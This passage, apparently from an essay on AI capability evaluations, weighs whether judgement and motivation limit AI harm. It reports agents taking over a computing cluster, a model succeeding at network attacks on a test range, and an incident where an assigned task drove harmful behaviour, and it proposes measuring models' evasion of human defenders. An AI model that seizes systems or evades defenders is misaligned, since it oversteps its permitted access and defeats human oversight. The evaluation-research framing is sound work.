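The opposite reading is that puzzles measure a narrow skill, and that the real limits are coherence over long periods, judgement and motivation. More realistic work, such as the football-betting runs and METR's evaluation-design task, provides plenty of support for this. Christiano's example supports it too, since the agents that took over a cluster apparently had the skill to go further but not the motivation.

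However, these limits only protect against harms that require what the models lack. An attacker on a network gets quick and clear feedback, and needs much less judgement than someone designing an experiment or running a company. GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent enough to succeed on Zero Energy, where its typical successful run lasted almost two days. AISI's incident shows that an assigned task can be enough to motivate harmful behaviour. The argument that poor judgement limits AI systems is strongest for the largest harms, such as taking over a government, because a system would have to predict the reactions of many people and couldn't try again if it failed.

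Evasion is the most practical ability to test next, because models' measured skills lag there and human defenders would make a difference. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. If models that solve Zero Energy every time start to fail once defenders are watching, the weakest-ability model would describe them well, and progress in evasion would be a better warning sign than progress in planning.
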